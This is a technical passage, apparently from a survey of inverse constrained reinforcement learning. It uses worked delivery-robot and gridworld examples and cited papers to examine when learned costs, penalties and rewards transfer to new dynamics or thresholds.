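With a budget, however, the three conditions also allow costs that don't explain the expert's choice. If the corridor's cost is lowered to 1.2 and nothing else changes, all three conditions still hold, because the corridor still costs more than the lobby and the storeroom still costs less. But an operator who took the corridor on five trips in six and the storeroom on the sixth would stay exactly on the limit and average 8.67 points, more than the lobby's 8. The conditions allow this because they don't require the same λ to work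 for every action. The lobby is the best choice only if a single λ satisfies Aʳ ≤ λ(Qᶜ − Vᶜ) for every action. When the corridor costs 3, any λ between 1 and 6 works. When it costs 1.2, no λ works, because the corridor requires a λ of at least 10 and the storeroom requires one of at most 6.

### Different costs with the same safe policies

Two pairs of cost and threshold are equivalent if they allow exactly the same policies. The simplest example is scaling. Measuring disturbance in units half as large doubles every cost, so the threshold must double too. If it stayed at 1, the lobby's cost would no longer be within it.

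Shaping is less obvious. Adding (E − γP)V to the cost changes a trip's discounted total by

Σₜ γᵗ [V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)] = V(s₀)

in expectation, because each term cancels part of the next and only the value at the starting state s₀ survives. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the constraint keeps its meaning only if the threshold shifts too. For any k > 0 and any V, the pair (c, ε) is equivalent to

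(kc + (E − γP)V, kε + E[V(s₀)])

where E[V(s₀)] is the average of V over starting states. For a typical soft constraint there are no other equivalents. (More precisely, this holds if the robot can reach every state and there are policies that use every action on both sides of the limit.) For a hard constraint with non-negative costs there are many more, because only the set of forbidden pairs matters and each of them can have any positive cost.

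The same shift is harmless in a reward, because a reward has no threshold. If the robot gets two extra points for leaving the mail room by any route, the corridor, lobby and storeroom are worth 12, 10 and 4, which leaves their order unchanged. This is why inverse reinforcement learning without constraints recovers a reward only up to shaping, a result that fails when constraints are active, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows. But if the cost of leaving the mail room rises by two units, the routes cost 5, 3 and 2. The limit is still 1, so the robot can't use any of them to make a delivery.

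Yue and colleagues extend the equivalence from rewards to costs by treating two costs as equivalent when their penalised rewards, r − λc, differ only by shaping. They leave the threshold unchanged. This is correct for a fixed λ, because shaping doesn't change the best policy for the penalised reward. But an algorithm finds λ by comparing the policy's cost with the threshold, and shaping changes that cost unless the potential V averages zero over the starting states.

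The two explanations of the lobby's cost differ only by this kind of shaping. V is 2 in the lobby and 0 everywhere else. Every trip starts in the mail room, where V is 0, so the threshold stays the same. In the source building, each policy has the same total under both costs.

### What the shaping leaves behind under a new law

Now let the transition law change from P to P'. The shaping term in the learned cost still contains the old P, so it no longer cancels completely. Split it into two parts:

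V − γPV = (V − γP'V) + γ(P' − P)V

The bracket cancels under the new law just as the original did under the old one, leaving V(s₀). The remaining part is a residue, and a policy π accumulates

γ Σₜ γᵗ E'[ ((P' − P)V)(sₜ,aₜ) ]

where E' is the expectation under π and P'. This total depends on which state-action pairs the policy visits, so it differs from policy to policy.

If the robot's wheels get it up the ramp only half the time, it stays in the lobby after each failure and tries again. A cost for entering the lobby then applies once per trip, while a cost for driving at the ramp applies on every attempt.

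| | Cost of entering | Cost of the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the lobby | 1 | 0 |
| Each attempt at the ramp | 0 | 2 |
| Total for a lobby trip, old wheels | 1 | 1 |
| Total for a lobby trip, new wheels | 1 | 1.33 |

The formula gives the same difference. The expected V after an attempt at the ramp rises from 0 to 1, so the residue is 0.5 per attempt. The expected discounted number of attempts per lobby trip is 2/3, so the difference is 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3.

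If the true cost is the one for entering and the program has inferred the one for the ramp, the robot gives up a safe route. If the true cost is the one for the ramp and the program has inferred the one for entering, the robot keeps using a route that now exceeds the limit by a third. Both costs explained the operator's behavior perfectly, so more recordings of the same trips wouldn't have shown which one was true.

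Changing the threshold can't fix the problem either. Suppose the program has inferred the ramp cost and someone raises the limit to 1.33 so that the robot can use the lobby again. The corridor and the storeroom have no residue, so the new limit is too high for them. The robot could now take the corridor on four trips in nine and the storeroom on the rest, at an average true cost of 1.33.

The residue vanishes if V has the same expected value after every action under both laws. This is always true when V is constant. Hard constraints meet the condition because their V is zero, and Yue and colleagues base their safety guarantee for hard constraints on costs of this kind. The same term appears when the dynamics haven't changed but the program has estimated them badly. In the 2024 paper, Yue and colleagues bound the error in an inferred cost by γ|(P − P̂)V|, where P̂ is the estimated law, plus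 an error in the reward advantages. The error in the advantages remains for hard constraints. It matters most when a forbidden action is only slightly better than the expert's, because a small error can then make the forbidden action look no better.

### Tasks that tempt the expert elsewhere

Some of the ambiguity comes from watching only one task. Suppose the operator also has to collect parcels from the storeroom. If the operator goes in, the storeroom is allowed, and if the operator leaves the parcels there, entering must have a cost. In 2018, Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning one constraint shared by several tasks. Their method samples trajectories that must be unsafe and looks for a forbidden region consistent with both these trajectories and the safe demonstrations.

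*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* applies the idea to neural networks. The tasks have different known rewards but the same dynamics and constraint. The method trains one policy per task and searches for a single constraint that best separates all the policies from the experts. The main purpose of the method is to prevent over-restriction, because a program with data from only one task can always explain the expert's behavior by forbidding everything the expert did not do.

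This was tested with a simulated Ant on ten tasks with different starts and goals, in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. From one task, the program learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them, or taking the largest value in each place, didn't work either. Training one constraint on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

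In the building with a disturbance budget, two tasks are almost enough to determine the costs. In the second task, the lobby route is worth only 2 points and the other routes are worth the same as before. The best policy takes the corridor on one trip in three and the storeroom on the other two. Both experts would earn more points by using the corridor more often, so both must be exactly at the limit. The lobby therefore costs 1, and a third of the corridor's cost plus two-thirds of the storeroom's also equals 1. If the storeroom is known to cost nothing, the corridor must cost 3.

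The paper's general result is that demonstrations determine the true cost up to scaling if they come from as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs, all exactly at the cost limit and none a mixture of the others. This can't be quite right in a discounted problem, because a shaping term has the same total under every policy, so comparing policies can't reveal it. The lemma also requires optimal experts who use every action. An expert who maximizes reward minus a fixed multiple of cost is indifferent between all actions only if the reward equals that multiple of the cost, up to shaping, and few real tasks meet this condition.

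The paper describes its assumptions as strong and proves a weaker guarantee for realistic use. If the tasks are drawn at random from some distribution and there are enough of them, policies trained under the learned constraint are nearly as safe as the experts, on average over new tasks from that distribution. The number of tasks required grows with the square of the episode length. These results do not cover a new transition law.

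More tasks in the same building wouldn't separate the cost of entering the lobby from the cost of the ramp either, as long as every trip starts in the mail room. A trip that starts in the lobby could separate them. If the same limit of 1 applies there, driving up the ramp costs 0 if the cost is for entering the lobby and 2 if it is for using the ramp, so an operator who makes that trip rules out the ramp cost. Without such a trip, the program needs demonstrations under different dynamics.

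### Staying inside what experts have done

Lindner and colleagues avoid choosing a cost for unobserved behaviour. The experts must be safe but needn't be optimal, and the method doesn't require their rewards. It summarises each expert by its feature expectations, the discounted totals of a list of features along its trips, and assumes the true costs are linear in these features. In a finite problem, the features can be the state-action pairs.

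A mixture of safe policies is safe, because its cost is the same mixture of their costs. The method therefore accepts every policy whose feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the experts' feature expectations, meaning that they equal some weighted average of them. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the hull, there are costs and rewards under which all the experts are optimal and that policy is unsafe.

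With only the lobby trips, the hull is a single point, so the robot may only repeat them. With the operator who mixes the corridor and the storeroom, and a third who always takes the storeroom, the hull equals the whole set of safe policies. If the experts are optimal and their rewards are linear and come from the same distribution as those of the new tasks, the expected loss from staying inside the hull falls to zero as the number of experts grows. With few experts, the loss can be large. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* criticises the method because an agent that can only recombine earlier behaviour may do badly on a new task.

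Lindner and colleagues prove that there may be no single penalty that works when added to every task's reward. Suppose the corridor has a reward of 10 and the other routes have a reward of 2. The best policy mixes the corridor and the storeroom, and this mixture is optimal under a penalty only if the corridor's penalty is exactly 8 higher than the storeroom's. If the corridor's reward is 30 instead, the best policy is the same mixture, but the difference in penalties must be 28. A cost with a threshold handles both tasks because the multiplier λ can change with the reward.

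A policy's cost depends on the transition law only through its feature expectations, so a policy is still safe under a new law if its feature expectations under that law lie inside the old hull. However, there may be few such policies, or none. With the old wheels, each entry into the lobby led to a discounted total of half an attempt at the ramp, and every point in the hull has this ratio. With the new wheels, the total is two-thirds, so if the features are the state-action pairs, every policy that uses the lobby is outside the hull. The robot can still use the storeroom, or mix it with the corridor, but if the demonstrations had included only lobby trips, it would have no permitted policy left.

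To train an agent, the method converts the hull into a list of costs and thresholds, but the theorem justifying this conversion assumes identical dynamics. In the source environment, "three times the corridor entries plus the lobby entries is at most 1" allows the same policies as "three times the corridor entries plus twice the ramp attempts is at most 1". Under the new dynamics, the first rule permits entering the lobby on every trip and the second doesn't. Unless the conversion also keeps the old ratio of lobby entries to ramp attempts as a constraint, we again have to choose which of the two carries the cost. Lindner and colleagues report safe transfer to different environments as well as different tasks, but their guarantee for the converted constraint doesn't extend to new dynamics.

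### Constraints that never come into play

In *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) study constraints that involve several agents, such as how far apart two robots must stay. In their demonstrations, no robot could improve its own path by changing it slightly while the others kept to theirs. They look for all values of the constraint's parameters that are consistent with this, and treat a trajectory as safe only if every one of those values allows it. If the true value is among them, any such trajectory is safe. In their simulations, plans based on a single best guess sometimes violated the true constraint.

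The same caution would help the delivery robot. Suppose its program specifies that the storeroom has zero cost, but not how the lobby's cost divides between entering and the ramp. If costs are non-negative, the lobby's cost on the new wheels is at most 1.33, the value in the table. The robot can satisfy the constraint under every candidate cost function by using the lobby on at most three trips in four and the storeroom on the rest.

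Zhang and colleagues also prove that no number of demonstrations can determine the value of some bounds. If the other constraints, including the dynamics, already keep the agents strictly inside a bound, that bound has no effect on their behaviour. Any other value that is also too loose to matter produces exactly the same set of possible demonstrations. The theorem concerns several agents, but the argument also works for one.

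Demonstrations are harder to improve when the robot can't enter a storeroom than when the operator has no reason to send it there. Giving the operator parcels to collect from the storeroom might reveal whether entry is allowed, but not if the robot is too wide for the door. A narrower robot would fit, but the old recordings contain no evidence about whether it should go in. A planner that satisfied every candidate constraint the recordings hadn't ruled out would keep the narrower robot out, even if the storeroom were safe.

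## Learning a reward when the constraint is already known

People sometimes know a safety rule but not the goal behind the behavior it limits. A hospital may have a written limit on how often its delivery robot uses a corridor, but no record of how much the operator values faster delivery. The learning program then has to infer the reward from the known constraint and the recorded demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied this reverse problem in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and asked when a reward learned this way still works under a new transition law or threshold. The usual argument for learning a reward instead of copying the expert is that the reward transfers, so we can compare learned constraints with their results.

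### Two actions and a cap

Their smallest example has one state and two actions. Action A has a reward of 0, action B has a reward of 2, and the expert may choose B at most 75 per cent of the time. The expert maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the choice, −Σ p log p, which is larger when the probabilities are more even. Without a cap, this is the noisily optimal expert from the first section, who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If B's reward is higher than A's by d, the probability of choosing B is

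p(d) = eᵈ / (1 + eᵈ)

For d = 2, this is 88 per cent. The expert's payoff rises steadily up to that point, so with the cap the best choice is exactly 75 per cent.

The program is given the cap and the expert's 75 per cent rate of choosing B. An expert without a cap would choose B that often if eᵈ = 3, so d = log 3, or about 1.10. With any larger d, the capped expert still chooses B 75 per cent of the time, because the cap rules out choosing it more often. Every reward difference of log 3 or more therefore explains the behaviour equally well.

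Once the cap is removed, an agent that learned a difference of 1.10 still chooses B 75 per cent of the time, and one that learned a difference of 10 chooses B almost always. An agent with the true reward would choose B 88 per cent of the time. The best possible score, measured by the true reward plus entropy, is 2.13. The first agent falls short of this by about 0.06 and the second by about 0.13.

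A tighter cap makes the recordings even less informative about the reward. With a cap of 25 per cent, any reward difference at or above −1.10 would explain the expert's choices, so the recordings wouldn't even show which action has the higher reward.

### What an active constraint adds

A constraint is active if the expert's expected cost is exactly at the threshold. For an entropy-regularised expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the rewards that explain the behaviour are exactly those of the form

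r = log π_E + (E − γP)V + k₁c₁ + k₂c₂ + …

Here π_E(a|s) is the expert's probability of taking action a in state s, and V is any potential. The costs of the active constraints are c₁, c₂ and so on, and each k is any non-negative number. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, and the formula gives the entropy bonus a weight of 1.

The term with V is the potential shaping from the previous section, applied to a reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) showed that, in finite problems without constraints, this shaping is the only ambiguity for this kind of expert. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces, except that the reward is also ambiguous in places the optimal policy has no chance of visiting.

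The cost terms form a cone, a set that extends without limit in some directions but not in the opposite ones. Raising the reward of every state-action pair by k times its cost raises each policy's return by k times its total cost. The expert's policy already costs as much as the threshold allows, so no other permitted policy gains more than it does. In the two-action example, only B has a cost, so the program can add any positive amount to B's reward. It can't subtract freely, because if the reward difference fell below 1.10, the expert would choose B less than 75 per cent of the time.

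If the expert stays strictly within the limit, k must be zero and the constraint adds no ambiguity. Recordings of an expert at the limit are therefore less informative about the reward, even though determining the cost in the previous section required them.

The result also depends on the expert's randomness. If the expert never takes some action, the program can lower that action's reward without limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by removing the cap and replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities. The expert then always chooses B, which any reward difference of at least 1 explains. Entropy avoids the problem by giving every action some probability, but a real expert may never take some actions.

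### Folding the constraint into the reward

An expert with a reward difference of 1.10 and no cap also chooses B 75 per cent of the time. A program could therefore ignore the cap, run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and reproduce the behaviour perfectly. It would learn a difference of 1.10, which is the true difference of 2 minus a penalty of 0.90 for using B.

This works in general for entropy and other strictly convex regularisers. The constrained expert's policy is the only optimal policy for the unconstrained reward r − λ*c, where λ* is the best multiplier. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write this as r − Ψξ*, with Ψ for the costs and ξ* for the multipliers.)

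Without regularisation, penalising the reward with a fixed multiplier fails, because policies that break the limit can also be optimal for the penalised reward, as with the robot at λ = 2 in the first section. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the hope that a fixed multiplier is enough the "scalarization fallacy". *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves that no fixed reward on state-action pairs can express a broad class of problems that includes constrained ones. An entropy bonus avoids this because it isn't part of the reward, and it gives the penalised problem a single best policy.

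The best multiplier depends on the transition law, as the first section noted, so the merged reward contains a multiplier fitted to the source environment. In the delivery robot example, the corridor route is again worth 10 points and the lobby route 8, a difference of 2. Suppose the robot may use the corridor on at most three-quarters of its trips, and the operator chooses between the routes in the noisy way described above. With one set of new wheels, half the robot's turns towards the lobby slide it into the corridor. With another set, half its turns towards the corridor slide it into the lobby. Neither set changes what a route is worth once the robot is on it.

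The table gives the share of trips through the corridor. The learned reward is the smallest difference that explains the operator, 1.10.

| | Original wheels | Slides into the corridor | Slides into the lobby | Original wheels, cap lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, with any cap in force | 75% | 75% | 37% | 88% |
| Learned reward, with any cap in force | 75% | 75% | 32% | 75% |
| Learned reward alone | 75% | 82% | 32% | 75% |
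| Correct multiplier | 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When the robot slides into the corridor, it must aim for the lobby at least half the time to stay within the cap. A noisy chooser does that only if the corridor route is worth no more than the lobby route after the penalty, so the penalty has to rise to 2. The merged reward still contains the old penalty of 0.90, so the robot exceeds the cap. An agent that keeps the cap as a separate rule stays within it, even though its reward is wrong.

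When the robot slides into the lobby on its new wheels, it can't reach the cap. The constraint is therefore inactive and its correct penalty falls to zero, even though the threshold hasn't changed. Keeping the cap separate from the learned reward no longer helps, because the agent now depends on the part of the reward that the cap kept the demonstrations from revealing.

The best policy under a constraint can also depend on where the agent starts. In a two-state example from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), moving from the left state to the right earns a reward but counts against the constraint, while starting on the right creates slack. An agent that always starts on the left has to stay there. If it starts there three times in four, it may move a third of those times, and if it starts there at most half the time, it may always move. A merged reward can't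 reproduce this dependence, because an unconstrained problem always has one policy that is best from every starting point. The reward corrections that Yue and colleagues analyse are also merged rewards, but with an unknown cost.

### When a reward works under every nearby law

Under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's strict definition, learning generalises to a set of transition laws and thresholds if, under each of them, all the rewards that explain the expert lead to the same optimal behaviour. They assume entropy or a similar regulariser, and Slater's condition in the source. They prove that learning then generalises to every threshold combined with every transition law in some neighbourhood of the source law, however small, if and only if every reward that explains the expert equals the true reward plus a constant.

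One direction is easy because adding a constant to the reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The proof of the other direction starts by raising the thresholds until no constraint is active, which removes the cone. Two rewards then lead to the same behaviour only if they differ by potential shaping. The shaping term (E − γP)V depends on the transition law, so the same difference between the rewards must be a shaping term under every nearby law.

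The last step is to find two nearby laws whose shaping terms have only constants in common. With n states, this happens exactly when the matrix [E − γP₁, E − γP₂] has rank 2n − 1, a condition from *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). For example, two laws on a row of states satisfy this condition if, under the first, action A stays in the same state and action B moves one state along, and the second swaps the two actions.

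These laws may be very different from the source, so the proof mixes a small share τ of each into a law near the source. The rank is high enough whenever a certain determinant is nonzero. This determinant is a polynomial in τ and is nonzero at τ = 1, so it has only finitely many roots. We can therefore choose an arbitrarily small τ that works, and two tiny changes in the dynamics are enough to distinguish the true reward from any that differs from it by more than a constant.

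If there is more than one state and the reward can be any function of state and action, the condition always fails, even without a constraint. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) responds by choosing the dynamics under which to observe the expert, as a later section discusses. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem because shaping also depends on γ. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, except in trivial environments, a method that can't detect shaping under one discount factor doesn't learn enough to determine the optimal policies under another.

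The theorem rules out perfect transfer, but it doesn't show that transfer goes badly. For problems without constraints, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow a small loss and obtain a guarantee from a single expert. The bound on the loss depends on how well the reward fits the source and on the largest angle between the two laws' spaces of shaping terms. That angle is small when the laws are close.

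The 2023 theorem also has a strong requirement on thresholds, since it includes the case with no constraint. For unrestricted rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect the same result for small changes in the threshold, but they have not proved it.

### Restricting the possible rewards

A program can avoid the ambiguity if it knows enough about the form of the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = Φw, where each column of Φ is one feature. If no such sum except zero equals a shaping term plus a combination of the costs, only the true reward explains the expert. In matrix form, with Ψ for the costs and P₀ for the source law, the condition is

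rank[Φ, E − γP₀, Ψ] = rank Φ + rank[E − γP₀, Ψ]

Checking this condition requires knowing the transition law and the costs. No feature can meet it in the two-action example, because a constant and a bonus for B already generate every possible reward. Larger problems may have features that do.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a grid of 36 cells with four actions. Each move succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Two cells have a reward of 0.5 and the others have none. The agent may spend at most 2 per cent of its discounted time in each of two forbidden rectangles.

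They compared two sets of features. One has a feature for each of the 20 border cells and satisfies the rank condition. The other has a feature for each of the 36 cells and can't satisfy it, because a reward that can take any value in each cell can exactly reproduce the cost of a rectangle. With each set, they learned one reward that took the constraints into account and one that ignored them. They then trained agents on these rewards, with the original limits and without them. Losses are measured in true reward plus entropy, averaged over discounted time.

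| Learning method | Features | Loss under the original limits | Loss with the limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With constraints | 20 border cells | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| With constraints | All 36 cells | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0017 |
| Ignoring constraints | 20 border cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignoring constraints | All 36 cells | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The border features recovered the reward almost perfectly when the program was given the constraints. Using all 36 features gave a slightly worse result, but the loss was still small, at 0.0017. The learned reward can therefore be good even when the rank condition fails, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

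Of the programs that ignored the constraints, the one with more features fitted the source ten times better but transferred twice as badly. Its features let it build the penalty into the reward, where it remained after the limits were gone. In principle these features can express r − λ*c exactly, so the remaining loss of 0.010 in the source probably comes from the training procedure.

The experiment changed only the thresholds, so it supports the part of the theorem about constraints but doesn't test new dynamics. The rewards in the table came from the expert's exact visiting frequencies. If the rewards are learned from recorded trajectories instead, the number needed to guarantee a loss of at most ε in the source grows with 1/ε². For 36 features with values between 0 and 1, a loss of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 23,000 trajectories. In tests with 10 to 10,000 trajectories,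 the error in the learned policy fell towards zero when the program used the constraints and stayed large when it didn't.

### What each unknown has to get right

An agent follows the policy that its reward ranks highest among those the constraint allows. A new transition law changes which policies could be optimal, so a reward that has to work under any law must rank all policies correctly. By the theorem, the learned reward can differ from the true reward only by a constant. In the grid, which has 144 state-action pairs, 143 differences between rewards must therefore be correct.

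A hard constraint only has to separate allowed from forbidden, which takes 144 yes-or-no answers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, require c ≤ 0 at every step, so only the sign of c matters. A correct hard constraint also has no shaping term that could go wrong under new dynamics, as the previous section showed.

This advantage has limits. With a soft constraint, the sizes of the costs matter again, as the ramp example showed. The yes-or-no answers must also be correct for the target. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* compares learned constraints to value functions, which already incorporate the dynamics, rather than to rewards.

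Errors in the reward and errors in the constraint also have different effects. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that the loss from a wrong reward is at most proportional to the square of the error, after removing any shaping. Without the cap, an agent that learns a difference of 1.90 instead of 2 loses about 0.0005.

Now suppose the true rule forbids B completely. An agent with a threshold of zero never chooses B if B's learned cost is positive, however small. If the learned cost is exactly zero, the agent chooses B 88 per cent of the time. Using a small positive threshold, as Anwar and colleagues do, makes this change less abrupt, but then a positive learned cost that is too small can also allow violations.

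## A forbidden cell in a grid: penalties compared with prohibitions

A merged reward penalizes breaking the rule, so an agent will break it whenever the gain is large enough, while a hard constraint forbids breaking it whatever the gain. Scobee and Sastry already thought that a car's duty not to hit pedestrians was more naturally a hard constraint than a penalty. Penalties are easier to learn, however, and Yue and colleagues compared what happens to each when the environment changes.

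### The case for a penalty

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that the search for a constraint has the same optimal value with or without a Lagrange multiplier λ whenever the allowed cost functions form a convex cone, so any positive multiple of an allowed cost is also allowed. Doubling λ has the same effect on the policy as doubling the cost c, so a program that may choose a cost of any size can absorb λ into it and drop one of the three nested layers. Theremaining problem is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known reward, and its result is a reward correction.

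Hugessen and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on how far the robot may go in one direction. They compared it with a benchmark implementation of the method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the 2021 paper with the Ant experiments. Even the basic version of the simpler method broke the constraint less often, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary statistics. An improved version also earned significantly more reward before its first violation on all four. Most of the improvement came from penalising any cost that the program assigned to the expert's steps. They tuned one learning rate for each robot, whereas the ICRL methods needed many settings specific to each environment.

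Hugessen and colleagues are cautious in their conclusion because the two methods trained their policies with different reinforcement learning algorithms and results varied a lot between runs. They also rebuilt the ICRL method with their own algorithm, and it did worse than the benchmark version. So the experiments show that a correction can compete with ICRL in the source environment, but not that it is always better.

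The equivalence can also fail for soft constraints. Lindner and colleagues proved that in some constrained problems, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return has an unsafe optimal policy. One example is the robot in the first section, which may use the corridor on one trip in four. This failure doesn't affect the hard constraint in the grid below.

Yue and colleagues add a theoretical argument for corrections. They assume a simulator that can be queried about any state-action pair and returns a next state and an expert action. With S states, A actions and a target accuracy of ε, their upper bounds on the number of samples, leaving out logarithmic terms, are

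correction: 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

ICRL: γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

where R is the largest reward. The bound for ICRL is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 for γ = 0.7 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward advantages, which ICRL has to estimate in order to know which actions need a cost.

That factor leaves out σ, which contains the largest reward divided by the smallest nonzero reward advantage. In the grid below, with costs of at most 1, including σ raises the ratio from 11 to about 220. This ratio is still only a rough comparison, because ε measures error in a cost for ICRL but error in a reward for the correction. Both formulas are also upper bounds, so they don't prove that ICRL needs more samples. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) does report a lower bound for the set of rewards that explain an expert,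 and an algorithm that matches it. Still, the correction also learned faster in Yue and colleagues' experiments, so the direction of the difference is probably right.

### Ten cells and one shortcut

The worked example is a grid with two columns and five rows. The forbidden cell is (0,2), meaning column 0, row 2.

| Row | Column 0 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Goal | Free |
| 3 | Free | Free |
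| 2 | Forbidden | Free |
| 1 | Free | Free |
| 0 | Start | Free |

The robot can move up, down, left or right, and gets a reward of 10 for entering the goal, with a discount factor of γ = 0.7. At (0,1), the expert goes right, which takes the robot around the forbidden cell and into the goal on its fifth move, for a discounted reward of 0.7⁴ × 10 = 2.401. Going up would earn 0.7² × 10 = 4.9, because the robot would pass through the forbidden cell and enter the goal on its third move.

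To explain this, the program can add a penalty of 3 for entering (0,2). Going up is then worth 1.9, so the agent also goes right. Any penalty larger than 2.499 would have the same effect.

Yue and colleagues then raise the goal reward to 20 and make the robot unreliable in four cells, (0,1), (1,1), (1,3) and (1,4), with a "stochasticity" of 0.3. Going right is now worth 4.046 and going up is worth 6.8, so the agent drives over the forbidden cell.

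The example doesn't show which change was responsible, but the grid is small enough to work this out. For their larger grids, Yue and colleagues define a stochasticity of p as a probability p of moving in a random direction. We apply this rule to the four directions here and assume the robot stays where it is when it hits a wall. Their calculations treat moves out of (0,1) as certain, although they list that cell as unreliable, so the table does the same. For their target, this method gives 4.06 for going right, close to the published 4.046.

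| Goal reward | Robot's moves | Going right (safe) | Going up (forbidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reliable | 2.401 | 1.9 |
| 10 | Unreliable | 1.97 | 1.9 |
| 20 | Reliable | 4.802 | 6.8 |
| 20 | Unreliable | 4.046 | 6.8 |

Changing only the reward reverses the choice, but changing only the dynamics does not. Each extra unit of goal reward adds 0.49 to the value of going up and 0.24 to the value of going right, so with reliable moves the penalty of 3 stops working once the reward passes 12.

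The safe route was only narrowly better, though, because the unreliable moves removed 86 per cent of its advantage. If the reward stays at 10, the choice reverses when the probability of a random move reaches about 0.34. A command in one of the unreliable cells then succeeds about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent in Yue and colleagues' target. Making (0,1) unreliable as well hardly changes the 74 per cent figure.

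### How large a penalty is large enough

A correction of −3 is only one of many that explain the expert's demonstrations equally well. A correction of −6 would have kept the agent safe even in Yue and colleagues' target, where about −5.9 is enough. When the goal reward is 20, a penalty above 9.8 would make going up have negative value, so the agent would avoid the cell however bad the safe route became. A cautious engineer might therefore choose a very large penalty and expect it to work like a prohibition.

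This works as long as the move up always lands on the forbidden cell. Now suppose the goal reward is still 10 and a new robot has longer legs. Its move up from (0,1) clears the forbidden cell nine times in ten and lands on it the tenth time. With a penalty of k, going up is worth

0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (4.9 − k) = 6.79 − 0.1k

Going right is still worth 2.401, so the agent goes up unless the penalty k is above about 44. If going up lands it on the forbidden cell only one time in a hundred, k has to be above about 458 to make it go right. Here the dynamics alone reverse the choice, because they make the forbidden move more attractive rather than making the safe one worse. The chance of landing on the cell can be arbitrarily small, so no finite penalty prevents the forbidden move under every transition law. A prohibition on entering the cell rules out the move however small that chance is, as long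 as it isn't zero.

That strictness can keep an agent from reaching the goal. If (0,1) is as unreliable as Yue and colleagues list it, every route to the goal in their target carries some risk of entering the forbidden cell. Even a robot that starts by going right has to pass through (1,1), where it can slip left to (0,1) and then slip upward. The chance of this is at least 0.075 × 0.075, or about one in 180, so an agent with a threshold of zero must stay in the bottom row. The prohibition appears to have no downside in the example only because the calculations ignore slipping at (0,1).

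Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally against fixed penalties in deep learning. A penalty's coefficient sets a trade-off between the objective and the requirement, and only indirectly determines the level the system meets. In one example, it took seven training runs to find a coefficient that made a neural network about 50 per cent sparse, which a constrained method can do in one. They argue that coefficients rarely carry over to another task, while stated limits do so more naturally. They also point out that lowering a coefficient relaxes a safety rule but can pass for routine tuning. In the grid, raising the goal reward relaxes the rule just as effectively, even if the coefficient stays the same. Ramirez and colleagues don't object to penalties for soft preferences, and they accept that a constraint met in training may fail on new data.

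Hugessen and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. They propose treating the learned penalty as a cost in the new task, rather than as a penalty, and finding a new multiplier for it. They conclude that learning by the simpler method involves "no loss in the transferability". This works in the grid. A correction of −3 on (0,2) becomes a cost of 3, and with a threshold of zero the size of that cost no longer matters.

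But a correction can also contain penalties that have no effect in the source. The expert never needs to enter (1,0), so a program could penalise that cell too without changing the best route. If that penalty were treated as a prohibition, it would close a safe cell. Hugessen and colleagues' method keeps costs low only on states that the expert visited and lets them grow elsewhere, so it may prohibit too much. Yue and colleagues transferred the correction as part of the reward and didn't test it as a prohibition, so their results are more about how to use a learned function in the target than about how to learn it.

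### Three ways the values can shift

Yue and colleagues' Theorem 5.3 gives conditions under which a correction fails. Let Q(s,a) be the value of an action in the source under the corrected reward, if the agent follows the expert's policy π afterwards. Let Q' be the same value in the target, with a new reward r', a new law P' and a new expert policy π'. Then

Q' − Q = (I − γP'π')⁻¹ [ (r' − r) + γ(P' − P)π'Q + γP(π' − π)Q ]

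The inverse matrix adds up the effects over all later steps. Inside the bracket, r' − r is the change in the reward. The term with P' − P measures how the new law changes where each action leads, valued at the old Q. The term with π' − π appears because an expert in the target may act differently later, which changes what an action is worth now.

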